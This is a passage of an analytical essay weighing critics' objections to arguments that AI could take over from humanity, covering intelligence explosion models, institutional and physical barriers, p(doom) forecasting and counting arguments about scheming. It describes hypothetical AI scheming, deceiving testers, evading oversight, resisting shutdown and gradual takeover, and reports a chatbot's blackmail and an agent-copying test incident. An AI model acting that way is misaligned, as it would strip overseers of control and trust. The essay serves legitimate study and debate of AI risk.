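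The parody shows that one thing can be bigger than another even though size has many dimensions, but not that AI will exceed humans on every dimension, as the ship does. If a machine were as long as a ship but lighter than a person, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was bigger than a person. So Pinker is right that "more intelligent" may have no clear meaning for a system that is better than people at some things and worse at others, and Alexander is right that this would stop mattering if AI came to surpass people at everything.

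A newer version of the objection weakens forecasts more than it weakens the takeover argument. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published in Notes from the Circus, Mike Brock criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing about "linearly increasing intelligence". The phrase is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of something, as they are with metres. Brock makes the same complaint about the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high school student and then extended the line. School grades put children in order, but nobody has shown that the distance from one grade to the next is a fixed amount of intelligence. If Brock is right, a straight line on a chart of AI intelligence gives no good reason to expect superintelligence in a particular year. The premise that AI will become more capable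 than humans would survive, because it only requires that levels of capability can be ranked.

Pinker's point about knowledge has a mathematical relative in Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). Bostrom's scenario requires an agent that rapidly gets better at predicting its surroundings by modifying itself, and Benthall uses a Bayesian model of reasoning to argue that self-modification alone has important limits. In Bayesian terms, an agent that is deciding between two theories starts with some odds and multiplies them by how much better one theory predicts the data than the other:

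new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under theory A ÷ probability of the data under theory B)

A cleverer agent can do this calculation faster and more accurately, and it can think of better theories. But if two theories predict the existing data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however long the agent thinks. To change the odds, it has to collect new data, which may mean waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

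A takeover wouldn't require omniscience, only enough of an advantage over people. The need for data from the world rules out a machine that becomes all-knowing in a sealed room, but a system with an internet connection can read, run experiments in software and ask people to carry out others. Some kinds of progress also need very little new data. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't require observing a new fluid, and improving a computer program mostly requires running it.

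The same disagreement arises over recursive self-improvement. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* argued in 2024 that this process had already begun, without a sudden turning point. Meta had used its own language models for more than 30 tasks in preparing the training data for Llama 3.1, such as filtering and grading text. Yet the number of people credited had risen from around 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. The article predicted that AI would write 80% to 95% of the code for new models within a few years. It argued that automating the rest would then make little difference, because AI would already be doing most of the work.

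That last step is doubtful. If people do 5% of a project that has to be done in sequence, and AI does the other 95% instantly, the project can go at most 20 times faster, because the AI has to wait for the people. If they do 1%, the limit is 100 times. Handing over the last few per cent could therefore speed up the project more than handing over the first half. Running experiments and getting more chips would still take time, so the article may be right that there will be no leap in "minutes, hours, or days", the speed that Bostrom thought possible. But a process that takes two years could still leave governments very little time to respond.

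Pinker's objection therefore mostly suggests that a takeover would be slower and its date less certain. It would rule out takeover by superior intelligence only if AI permanently stayed below human level in some ability needed for takeover, and nobody has identified such an ability.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says that stories of AI seizing control wrongly assume that intelligence implies a will to power. People make this mistake, he thinks, because the two traits "just happened to come bundled in Homo sapiens". Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, which is competitive, but an engineer who builds an intelligent machine has no reason to give it that ambition. The introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him saying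 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI lacks the instinct to fight for survival and status. Animals have it, they argue, because those without it left fewer descendants, but AI never had to evolve. LeCun often adds that even among humans, the people who most want power are not generally the most intelligent.

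These points are a good answer to someone who thinks a machine will become ambitious once it is clever enough. But the takeover argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine would seek power only as a means to other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. According to a reader's comment under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Russell put this kind of argument to Pinker in a podcast debate. The reader mainly remembered Pinker's position as being that people worried about AI were needlessly projecting a will to power onto software.

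LeCun answered Russell more directly when the two argued online in 2019. He said no competent engineer would make fetching coffee the robot's only objective. Engineers would also tell it not to harm people, and would add safeguards whenever they noticed bad behaviour they hadn't foreseen. This is a much better reply than the one about evolution, because it addresses the step the takeover argument depends on. It shifts the dispute to whether developers can reliably give a system the objectives they choose and correct them later. Proponents argue separately that current training does not allow this, and Cotra's argument in particular concerns bad behaviour that engineers don't notice.

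Pinker argues that the machine in the paper clip story would be "artificially stupid" because it would pursue one goal and ignore every other, such as not turning people into paper clips. He says no technologically advanced society would invent such a machine and give it power. But he also says that intelligence "has to be defined relative to goals and the knowledge needed to attain them". By that definition, the machine is intelligent if it makes a great many paper clips. It may know that people object and carry on anyway.

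Pinker and Bostrom are closer here than either side usually admits, since both hold that intelligence does not determine what a system wants. Pinker infers that an intelligent machine needn't want to rule, and Bostrom infers that it needn't want to be kind. Both inferences are correct, but neither is enough to predict what a particular machine, trained in a particular way, will want.

The other half of Pinker's argument is that society would never empower such a machine. This is persuasive for a system that behaves absurdly in its first week, but less so for one that has behaved well throughout testing. The takeover argument also doesn't require a system with a single goal, because one with a dozen ordinary goals would do worse at all of them after being shut down.

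Kaplan objects to describing AI systems as having intentions. He warned Mounk that he would interrupt whenever Mounk did so, and said that nobody should imagine them having independent goals, "marrying our children and drinking all our fine wine". He compares them to a toy that turns out to be a choking hazard, which is dangerous in a way its maker did not foresee but has no intentions. The comparison fits many AI failures. It fits less well when a program can make a plan and try another approach when it meets an obstacle, because a toy cannot work around the precautions parents take. This behaviour can be described without attributing intentions to the program. A chess program does not want to win in the human sense, but its opponent still has to respond to its moves.

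The dominance objection removes one bad reason for expecting takeover. It shows that takeover is unlikely only if LeCun is also right that developers can instil the objectives they want and correct them. If he is, any remaining danger would come mainly from people who deliberately give AI systems harmful goals.

### Whether the physical world would stop it

Several scientists raised the physical objection with CNN in September 2026, in a story carried by Scripps News. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that designing a dangerous pathogen is far from having one that works. He compared the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can bring down the whole model. He said that if a good design were enough, developing new drugs would be easy. He also pointed out that information about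 chemical weapons has long been public, but such weapons are rare because laws, police and controls on supplies work well.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a similar point about nuclear facilities. They are air-gapped, meaning no network connects them to the public internet, and engineers build them to much stricter standards than ordinary software. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, needed someone to carry it in on a USB drive. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, said that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI makes some of the risks of nuclear war worse, but thinks the real danger is still the weapons themselves, not an imagined future AI.

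Robots have been slow to arrive too. CNN noted that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling the humanoid robot Optimus, and nobody is close to making robots that build more robots.

Nate Soares replied that these obstacles apply to an AI that takes our nuclear weapons, whereas he worries about one "that can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own weapons or something more advanced. Such a system might not need a human accomplice, since it could use an automated laboratory. Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He thinks they are acceptable in casual conversation, but that policy needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

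Xing and Soares each assume part of what the other disputes. Xing's examples show what stops people and present-day software, and he extends them to a system that might do several centuries' worth of research. Soares assumes that enough intelligence can make up for a lack of equipment, materials and time. His assumption is the weaker one, because even a perfect plan for a factory does not supply the concrete to build it. But an AI system could work with people who already have the concrete, by paying, deceiving or advising them.

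A simple calculation also supports Xing's comparison with Lego. If a plan has five steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time, so a frightening scenario with many steps is less likely than it sounds. But if the system can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. Which calculation is closer to the truth depends largely on whether people notice the failures. If they shut the system down after the first failed attempt, it can't make any more. The physical objection therefore depends on people watching and being able and willing to act.

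Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, sets out five scenarios in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. He orders them from vaguest to most precise, and says this is also roughly the order from least to most probable. In the vaguest, a superintelligence uses some method that humans can't imagine. Walsh is right to find this annoying, since nobody can examine an unspecified method. But vagueness does not make a prediction improbable. "Someone will burgle the house" is more probable than "someone will burgle the house through the kitchen window", because the first covers every way in. Walsh's order works only if the vague scenario excludes all known methods.

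According to the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), Pinker's November essay treats AI's dependence on human-made chips and human-generated electricity as insurance against apocalypse. This dependence is a strong reason to doubt that an AI system would kill everyone soon, because doing so would cut off its own power, but it is a weaker reason to doubt takeover. A system that needed workers could keep them at work, as human conquerors have usually done. Its need for people would not give them control if they had come to need it for their food, money and defence. Robbins reports that Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves.

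In AI 2027, for example, Agent-5 gets its authority by giving good advice, and governments build the factories and robots for it. Nothing Xing or Khlaaf described to CNN would have prevented that. Physical obstacles make extinction harder and slower, and make a sudden attack by a newly built system unlikely, but they don't rule out a takeover in which people do the physical work.

### Whether institutions will keep people in charge

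*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most developed version of this argument. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything without escaping human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which requires organisations to change how they work. A laboratory can develop a method quickly, but a hospital or court is slow to adopt it because mistakes there can do serious harm and someone is held responsible for them. Factories had electric motors for decades before they got much benefit, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

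Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which is the ability to change the world. People decide how much power a system receives. They can limit its access, monitor and audit what it does, and install mechanisms that stop it when something goes wrong. On this view, much future work will be supervising AI, and a system need not have perfect goals to be safe, just as a company does not need perfectly honest employees if it has good accounting. Their argument doesn't rule out misaligned AI, but it offers a way to live with imperfectly aligned systems.

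Walsh makes the same distinction by joking that turning the planet into paper clip factories would require planning permission. Even with permission, the public would protest, interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. Very intelligent people face obstacles like these all the time.

But it doesn't slow everyone equally. A court can stop someone who applies for permission, but it has less power over someone who hides the project or has persuaded the government that it is urgent. Slow adoption across the economy also gives little protection against what happens inside an AI company, which can use its own models for research without any outside customers. In both AI 2027 and Cotra's story about Magma, humans lose control inside the company first, which could happen before most hospitals have chosen an AI supplier.

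*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025, clarifies the limits of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The two groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until much more capable general systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not be in charge of critical systems. So a person who cites "normal technology" to show that superintelligence would be harmless is going further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that it will arrive and spread quickly.

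Kaplan comes to a similar conclusion by treating AI systems as products. He told Mounk that they can do a lot of damage, and that the important question is whether companies have tested them properly and put reasonable controls in place. In Lehmann's interview he says that a chatbot is like a dog that can bark but can't bite, that agents are different, and that people should worry about cybersecurity and product liability. Pinker has similar concerns. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his open letter, says that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly.

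That admission is a problem for the institutional reply, which relies on companies behaving sensibly. Kaplan's reading of the Hugging Face incident raises the same problem. He says that one program had launched many copies of itself to work on separate problems, as its operators had told it to, after the company had deliberately switched off the safety controls for the test. Many people believed that a thousand AI agents had conspired to escape. Kaplan thinks the test environment failed and the agents didn't break out, and the words that come to his mind are "incompetence and negligence".

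He may well be right to blame the company, but if a leading developer can run such a test negligently in 2026, critics can't assume that developers will supervise much more capable systems with care. It is also not reassuring that the thousand agents were really one program, because Yudkowsky and Soares list the ability to run many copies with a shared aim among the reasons that AI would win.

Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who used to worry about AI doom, makes an argument that doesn't require institutions to be competent from the start. In Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he argues that harms well short of extinction will come first and give people a chance to stop the systems responsible. He suggests that the government could bomb the data centre if a company could no longer switch off its own AI. Shapira answers that he can't see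 who at each of these companies is supposed to be responsible for shutting the AI down. Korman replies that somebody will act when things get bad enough, as people always have. He says his opponents must convince him that a harmful trend would continue to extinction with nobody able to reverse it.

Ordinary technologies became safer through accidents, so, as Korman points out, pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares most need to explain why AI would give no useful warning or why people would ignore it. But humanity's record of survival is a biased sample, because nobody would be around to discuss a catastrophe that had wiped humanity out. A warning also helps only if people interpret it correctly, and Cotra worried that a company would punish the behaviour it had caught and carry on.

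Carlsmith's calculation shows how much this dispute affects the estimated risk. Suppose a critic accepts four of his six figures, including those for how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align, but thinks early accidents would prompt a good response. She lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 65% to 30%, and the chance that such a disaster grows into permanent disempowerment from 40% to 10%. Carlsmith's total then falls from about 5% to about 0.6%. Agar is similarly optimistic on more general grounds, arguing that unfriendly superintelligence is one of the problems that it is rational to expect people to solve.

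Prakash Narayanan's argument relies on competition between AI systems instead of human caution. Understanding AI made a related objection to Bostrom's "singleton", a single entity that controls the world. It compared the idea to films in which Alan Turing breaks the German codes with a handful of colleagues, although thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park. Having many AI systems makes it harder for one to defeat all the others, but humans might still lose control, as colonised peoples did despite competition between European empires. The systems might also make deals with one another, as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027.

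AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the argument for catastrophe before criticising it, says that badly motivated superhuman systems could take control either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources. The objection that institutions and slow adoption would prevent takeover applies mainly to the rapid version. A gradual takeover could proceed at the pace at which ministries, banks and armies normally work. Casper says he is relatively unworried about extinction from rogue superintelligence, but he mainly expects a gradual loss of human power, with a handful of companies controlling very capable AI and a public that has become enfeebled. Friction would slow that process and give people more chances to refuse, but it would not make them do so.

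## The argument that takeover claims are unsupported

A critic can answer a takeover claim by arguing that nobody has given good reasons to expect AI to escape human control. This is easier than defending a prediction that AI will stay under control, because one serious flaw can be enough to defeat an argument. But it also establishes less, since the conclusion of a flawed argument may still be true.

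### What defeating an argument achieves

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will take over this century. She reads Yudkowsky and Soares, finds them persuasive and raises her figure to 20%. The size of this step is easier to see in odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204, and 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25:

0.0204 × 12.25 = 0.25

The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, the fraction in Benthall's Bayesian formula. She has treated the argument as evidence that is about 12 times as likely if a takeover is coming as if one is not.

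Then a critic shows her that the argument doesn't work. The multiplier falls to 1, and she goes back to 2% rather than to zero, because her original 2% didn't come from the book. To go lower, she needs a reason to think takeover won't happen, such as the physical and institutional obstacles that Xing and Walsh describe. If she found evidence ten times as probable in a world without a takeover as in a world with one, her 2% would fall to about 0.2%.

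Rebuttals can also succeed in part. If two independent arguments, each with a multiplier of 3.5, raised her estimate to 20%, defeating one would leave her at about 7%. A failed argument can also count slightly against its conclusion. If able people have searched for a good argument for decades, and would probably have found one if the claim were true, their failure is weak evidence that the claim is false.

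A person's starting estimate matters as much as the argument. Someone who began at 0.01% and accepted the same argument in full would reach only about 0.12%. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, an essay by an optimist about AI safety, argues that much of a person's final estimate comes from where they started, and that arguments for catastrophe can be unfalsifiable and supported by little evidence without being wrong.

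### Testable and untestable claims

Khlaaf's complaint that nobody could prove or disprove the extinction claim is also the main criticism that *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three, who founded the AI company Mechanize, agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. But they want a theory that makes predictions about today's systems that could turn out to be wrong.

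Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives AI systems alien drives. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of evidence for this, including a Claude model resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a human being. Yudkowsky and Soares also regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

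The cookie comparison is only partly fair. People know a great deal about colleagues, including how rarely they poison anyone, and nobody has comparable experience of AI that is more capable than humans. But the comparison does support a sound objection to proponents who cite every blackmailing chatbot and ignore every honest one. Suppose the theory of alien drives implies a 30% chance that testers will catch a new model in serious deception, while a rival theory implies 10%. Catching it multiplies the odds in favour of alien drives by 3. Not catching it multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78, so anyone who counts the first result as support has to count the second as weak evidence against the theory.

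Takeover claims can still be tested in principle. The CNN story carried by Scripps News compares them unfavourably with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years, because people can check whether SpaceX has a vehicle, a lander or a base. But a takeover also has prerequisites that can be checked. According to Scribner, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Testers can measure each of these abilities. High scores would not prove that a takeover was coming, just as owning a lander doesn't prove that anyone will reach Mars. But if the scores stayed low while models improved at everything else, the claim would lose support.

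The two sides also predict different things. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe the way cars and planes did, with developers releasing versions, noticing problems and fixing them. They point out that language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through such patching. If they are right, a problem fixed in one model should mostly stay fixed in more capable ones, including when nobody appears to be watching. If Cotra is right that capable models learn to play the training game, the fixes should work best when a model recognises that it is being tested.

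Proponents sometimes reply that they can predict the outcome but not the steps, just as someone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win a game without predicting its moves. The comparison is less convincing because confidence in Stockfish comes from thousands of games that people have watched it win. In most fields, a theory that can predict an outcome can also predict some of the steps leading to it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month.

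A takeover claim is easier to test if it includes a date, but harder if it is stated as a probability. "AI will kill everyone by 2030" will be false if people are still alive in 2031. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is compatible with either outcome, so survival in 2036 would be only slight evidence against it. Judging the accuracy of someone's 10% forecasts requires many of them, but takeover can happen only once.

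### The trouble with p(doom)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence, but people treat a probability of AI extinction as evidence in itself. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

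One way to estimate a risk is induction from similar cases. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

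Another is deduction from a tested model. Although no asteroid has wiped out humanity, scientists can estimate the chance that one will, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises. They can also work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture, partly from data on nuclear weapons tests. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable model.

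That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this doesn't work for rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one in a million chance ten thousandfold. Her record looks almost identical because she is wrong only about events that hardly ever happen. Showing reliably that she is the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

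The philosopher Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and she writes in her book on prediction that forecasts of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the attention they get increases the risk, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety. Yet her own view that the most optimistic group of forecasters is probably nearest the truth is also a guess, and it needs as much support as the other forecasts.

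A number can look precise even when its author says it is rough. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes how one blogger assigned probabilities to 11 claims and combined them to get about 37.5%. He thought this was far too high, so he applied several corrections for bias and for factors the model had left out, which lowered it to 3.38%. A year later, his estimate was 17.42%. The corrections had cut his odds by a factor of about 17, so they affected the result more than the digits after the decimal point did.

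Readers of these estimates add to the confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They think officials who read these numbers are left with the same kind of vague fears that experts had tried to quantify.

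Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify costly restrictions, which is a narrower claim than people who cite them often assume. They accept forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, and they do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy as a complement to scenarios and qualitative predictions. Stating a figure lets others hold the forecaster to account, at least for near-term events. Someone who says that takeover is "a real possibility" might mean 1% or 40%, and others can't tell which without asking for a number. Governments also have to prepare for events that have never happened. For example, they can't wait for data on how often nuclear wars occur before deciding how many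 people should have to approve a launch.

The lack of a reference class weakens low estimates as much as high ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from the number of people AI has killed so far. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, and people are worried about future AI. A critic who says there is no basis for an estimate of 10% therefore can't conclude that the risk is about zero.

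A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a problem that better forecasting would not solve, which is that a low estimate of risk may already assume that people will work to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, the chance of extinction might be low because people would try to deflect it, but they would still need to do so. Likewise, a p(doom) of 5% may mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but the speaker expects people to work hard on it. A speaker who meant the second would be alarmed if that work stopped.

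*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in Breakthrough Journal, recommends tracing the routes to disaster instead. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, and say they have no special expertise in AI. Their example is a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tried to rule out extinction scenarios one by one. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly make enough potent greenhouse gas to do so. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. This good question shows that people can examine takeover claims piece by piece once the claims are specific enough. The essay also objects that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear exchange that killed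 hundreds of millions would be unthinkable too.

Its argument against the concept of misalignment is weaker. It calls the concept incoherent because people describe a model as misaligned both when it follows instructions to help make a bioweapon and when it ignores instructions and hacks a website to find an answer. But the word is clear enough once the speaker says whose intentions they mean. In the first case the model does what its user wants and its developer forbids, and in the second it does what neither of them wants.

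### Growth rates and the intelligence explosion

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's method belongs with theology, because it builds long chains of abstract reasoning about ideal, all-powerful beings and ends in salvation or doom. Other critics apply the comparison to the intelligence explosion, meaning very fast recursive self-improvement. They call belief in it fideism, or belief based on faith. The explosion would be a momentous future event of a kind nobody has seen. A rationalist would want a proof from nearly certain premises, and an empiricist would want observations. These critics say believers have neither, so their belief rests on faith even if the explosion eventually happens.

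The last step is right, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge. But the standard is too strict, because it would count almost every forecast of a new technology as unsupported. In 1939 nobody had seen an atomic bomb or could prove that one would work. But physicists had measured that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei, so they were relying on more than faith. Believers in an intelligence explosion need a similar measurement of how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next one.

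The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), argues that they don't have it. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that AI may come close to the human level. What he doubts is that AI would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In Bostrom's model, the speed of progress equals the design effort that goes into AI, divided by how hard it is to make further progress. Suppose that the effort rises in proportion to the AI's own intelligence, *I*. Everything then depends on what happens to the difficulty (*c* is a constant):

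| As intelligence rises, further progress becomes | Rate of growth | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| easier in proportion | *c* × *I*² | Intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time |
| neither easier nor harder | *c* × *I* | Exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time |
| harder in proportion | *c* | Steady growth, with no explosion |

Bostrom uses the assumption in the top row. In the version that Thorstad quotes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supports the assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He takes it as a sign that AI systems have doubled in capacity about every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

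Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed for each doubling rose about 18-fold. Intelligence also did not keep pace with hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

He thinks research generally becomes harder once the easy discoveries have been made. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Using AI to do the research wouldn't change this, he argues, because the difficulty comes from the problems and not from the people working on them. Growth that accelerates for a while also often stops accelerating. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population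 growth has since slowed.

Another of his arguments is weaker than it looks. He cites research that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The chess gains are measured in Elo points, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains a steady 100 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every four years. Whether this progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale, so the linear gains can't show that AI's power over its opponents grows slowly. Bostrom has the same problem, because he needs a scale on which "twice as intelligent" means something.

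Luuk (2026) states the bottleneck argument mathematically in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In his simulation, an agent makes discoveries by choosing which hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* are useful. Its chance of choosing well is β + (1 − β)*r*. If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, a brilliant agent with β = 0.9 chooses well 91% of the time and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the brilliant one is about 4.8 times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses are, it can't be more than nine times as fast (0.9 ÷ 0.1). In a physical field, where each test took 100 times as long as in a digital one, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital field.

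This result depends on the assumption that intelligence doesn't shorten the tests. A better scientist might design one experiment that answers ten questions, or run a hundred experiments at once. Luuk also acknowledges that the limits are much weaker in purely digital fields, which include much of AI research. The simulation is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would master biotechnology within days, but it provides little evidence about how fast AI could improve AI software over two years.

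Thorstad accepts that some takeover arguments don't need an intelligence explosion, and names Carlsmith's and Cotra's among those that try to do without one. He thinks proponents of these arguments have more to explain elsewhere. If AI develops slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so proponents must explain how it would still end up in charge. If it has no near-magical powers, they must show how it could gain permanent control through hacking, money and persuasion. If the danger is distant, they must explain why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a richer and better-informed generation. His paper, if it is right, removes the support for claims of a sudden takeover, while claims of a gradual one still need a separate argument.

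### Counting possible goals

A common argument that AI will probably be misaligned is based on the number of goals an AI might have. Many goals would lead an intelligent system, which researchers call a schemer, to behave well in training so that it could pursue them later. Only a few specific goals would make it behave well because it wanted to. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, the argument goes, training will probably produce one.

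Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply with a parody about a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 sums. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give nonsense for every other pair. Counting would therefore lead one to expect a network that memorises the examples and can't add. In practice, networks trained this way learn to add pairs that were not among the examples.

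Bad networks exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These were often close neighbours of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Training avoids the bad ones because it doesn't select networks at random.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probability to each possibility when they have no reason to prefer one. The answer then depends on how they divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the chance that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. If the line is drawn between two random points on the circle, the chance is 1/3.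 If it is drawn through a random point on a radius, at right angles to that radius, the chance is 1/2. If its midpoint is chosen at random from anywhere inside the circle, the chance is 1/4. Nobody can say which answer is right without knowing how the line is drawn. Similarly, a count of possible goals means little unless people know how training selects them.

Defenders of the argument answered that it would be a mistake to count every goal equally. They would give more weight to simple goals, which training seems to favour, and they think most of that weight still falls on goals people wouldn't want. They also pointed out that a network that has only memorised its examples fails on new ones, whereas a scheming network would pass because passing serves its purpose. The success of neural networks on new data therefore shows that training finds real patterns, but not whether a wish to help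 people is one of them.

A small experiment raised in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay gives some support to both sides. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right instead. When they moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, it learned to go for the coin. Training had produced the wrong goal, as pessimists expect, but a tiny change to the data corrected it. The researchers knew what to change because they saw the program run past the coin, but a scheming AI would not let them see such a mistake.

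Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument can't establish this, for the same reason that the reader with the flawed book went back to 2% and not to zero. They also need evidence that training works against scheming, and they give some briefly. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle sign that it is free to act. This is an argument that the claim is false, and it needs much more support than they provide. Their criticism also mostly doesn't apply to Cotra's case, since she reasons from what graders reward and not from the number of possible goals.

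### The burden of proof

When neither side can prove its case, each tends to say that the burden of proof is on the other. Thorstad puts it on believers in an intelligence explosion because extraordinary claims, by which he means claims that are improbable before one looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. But how improbable takeover seems at the outset depends on what it is compared with. It seems less improbable when compared with the many times more capable groups have taken power from less capable ones than when compared with past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. This is the reference class problem again, so a responder can't settle who has the burden of proof by calling the claim extraordinary.

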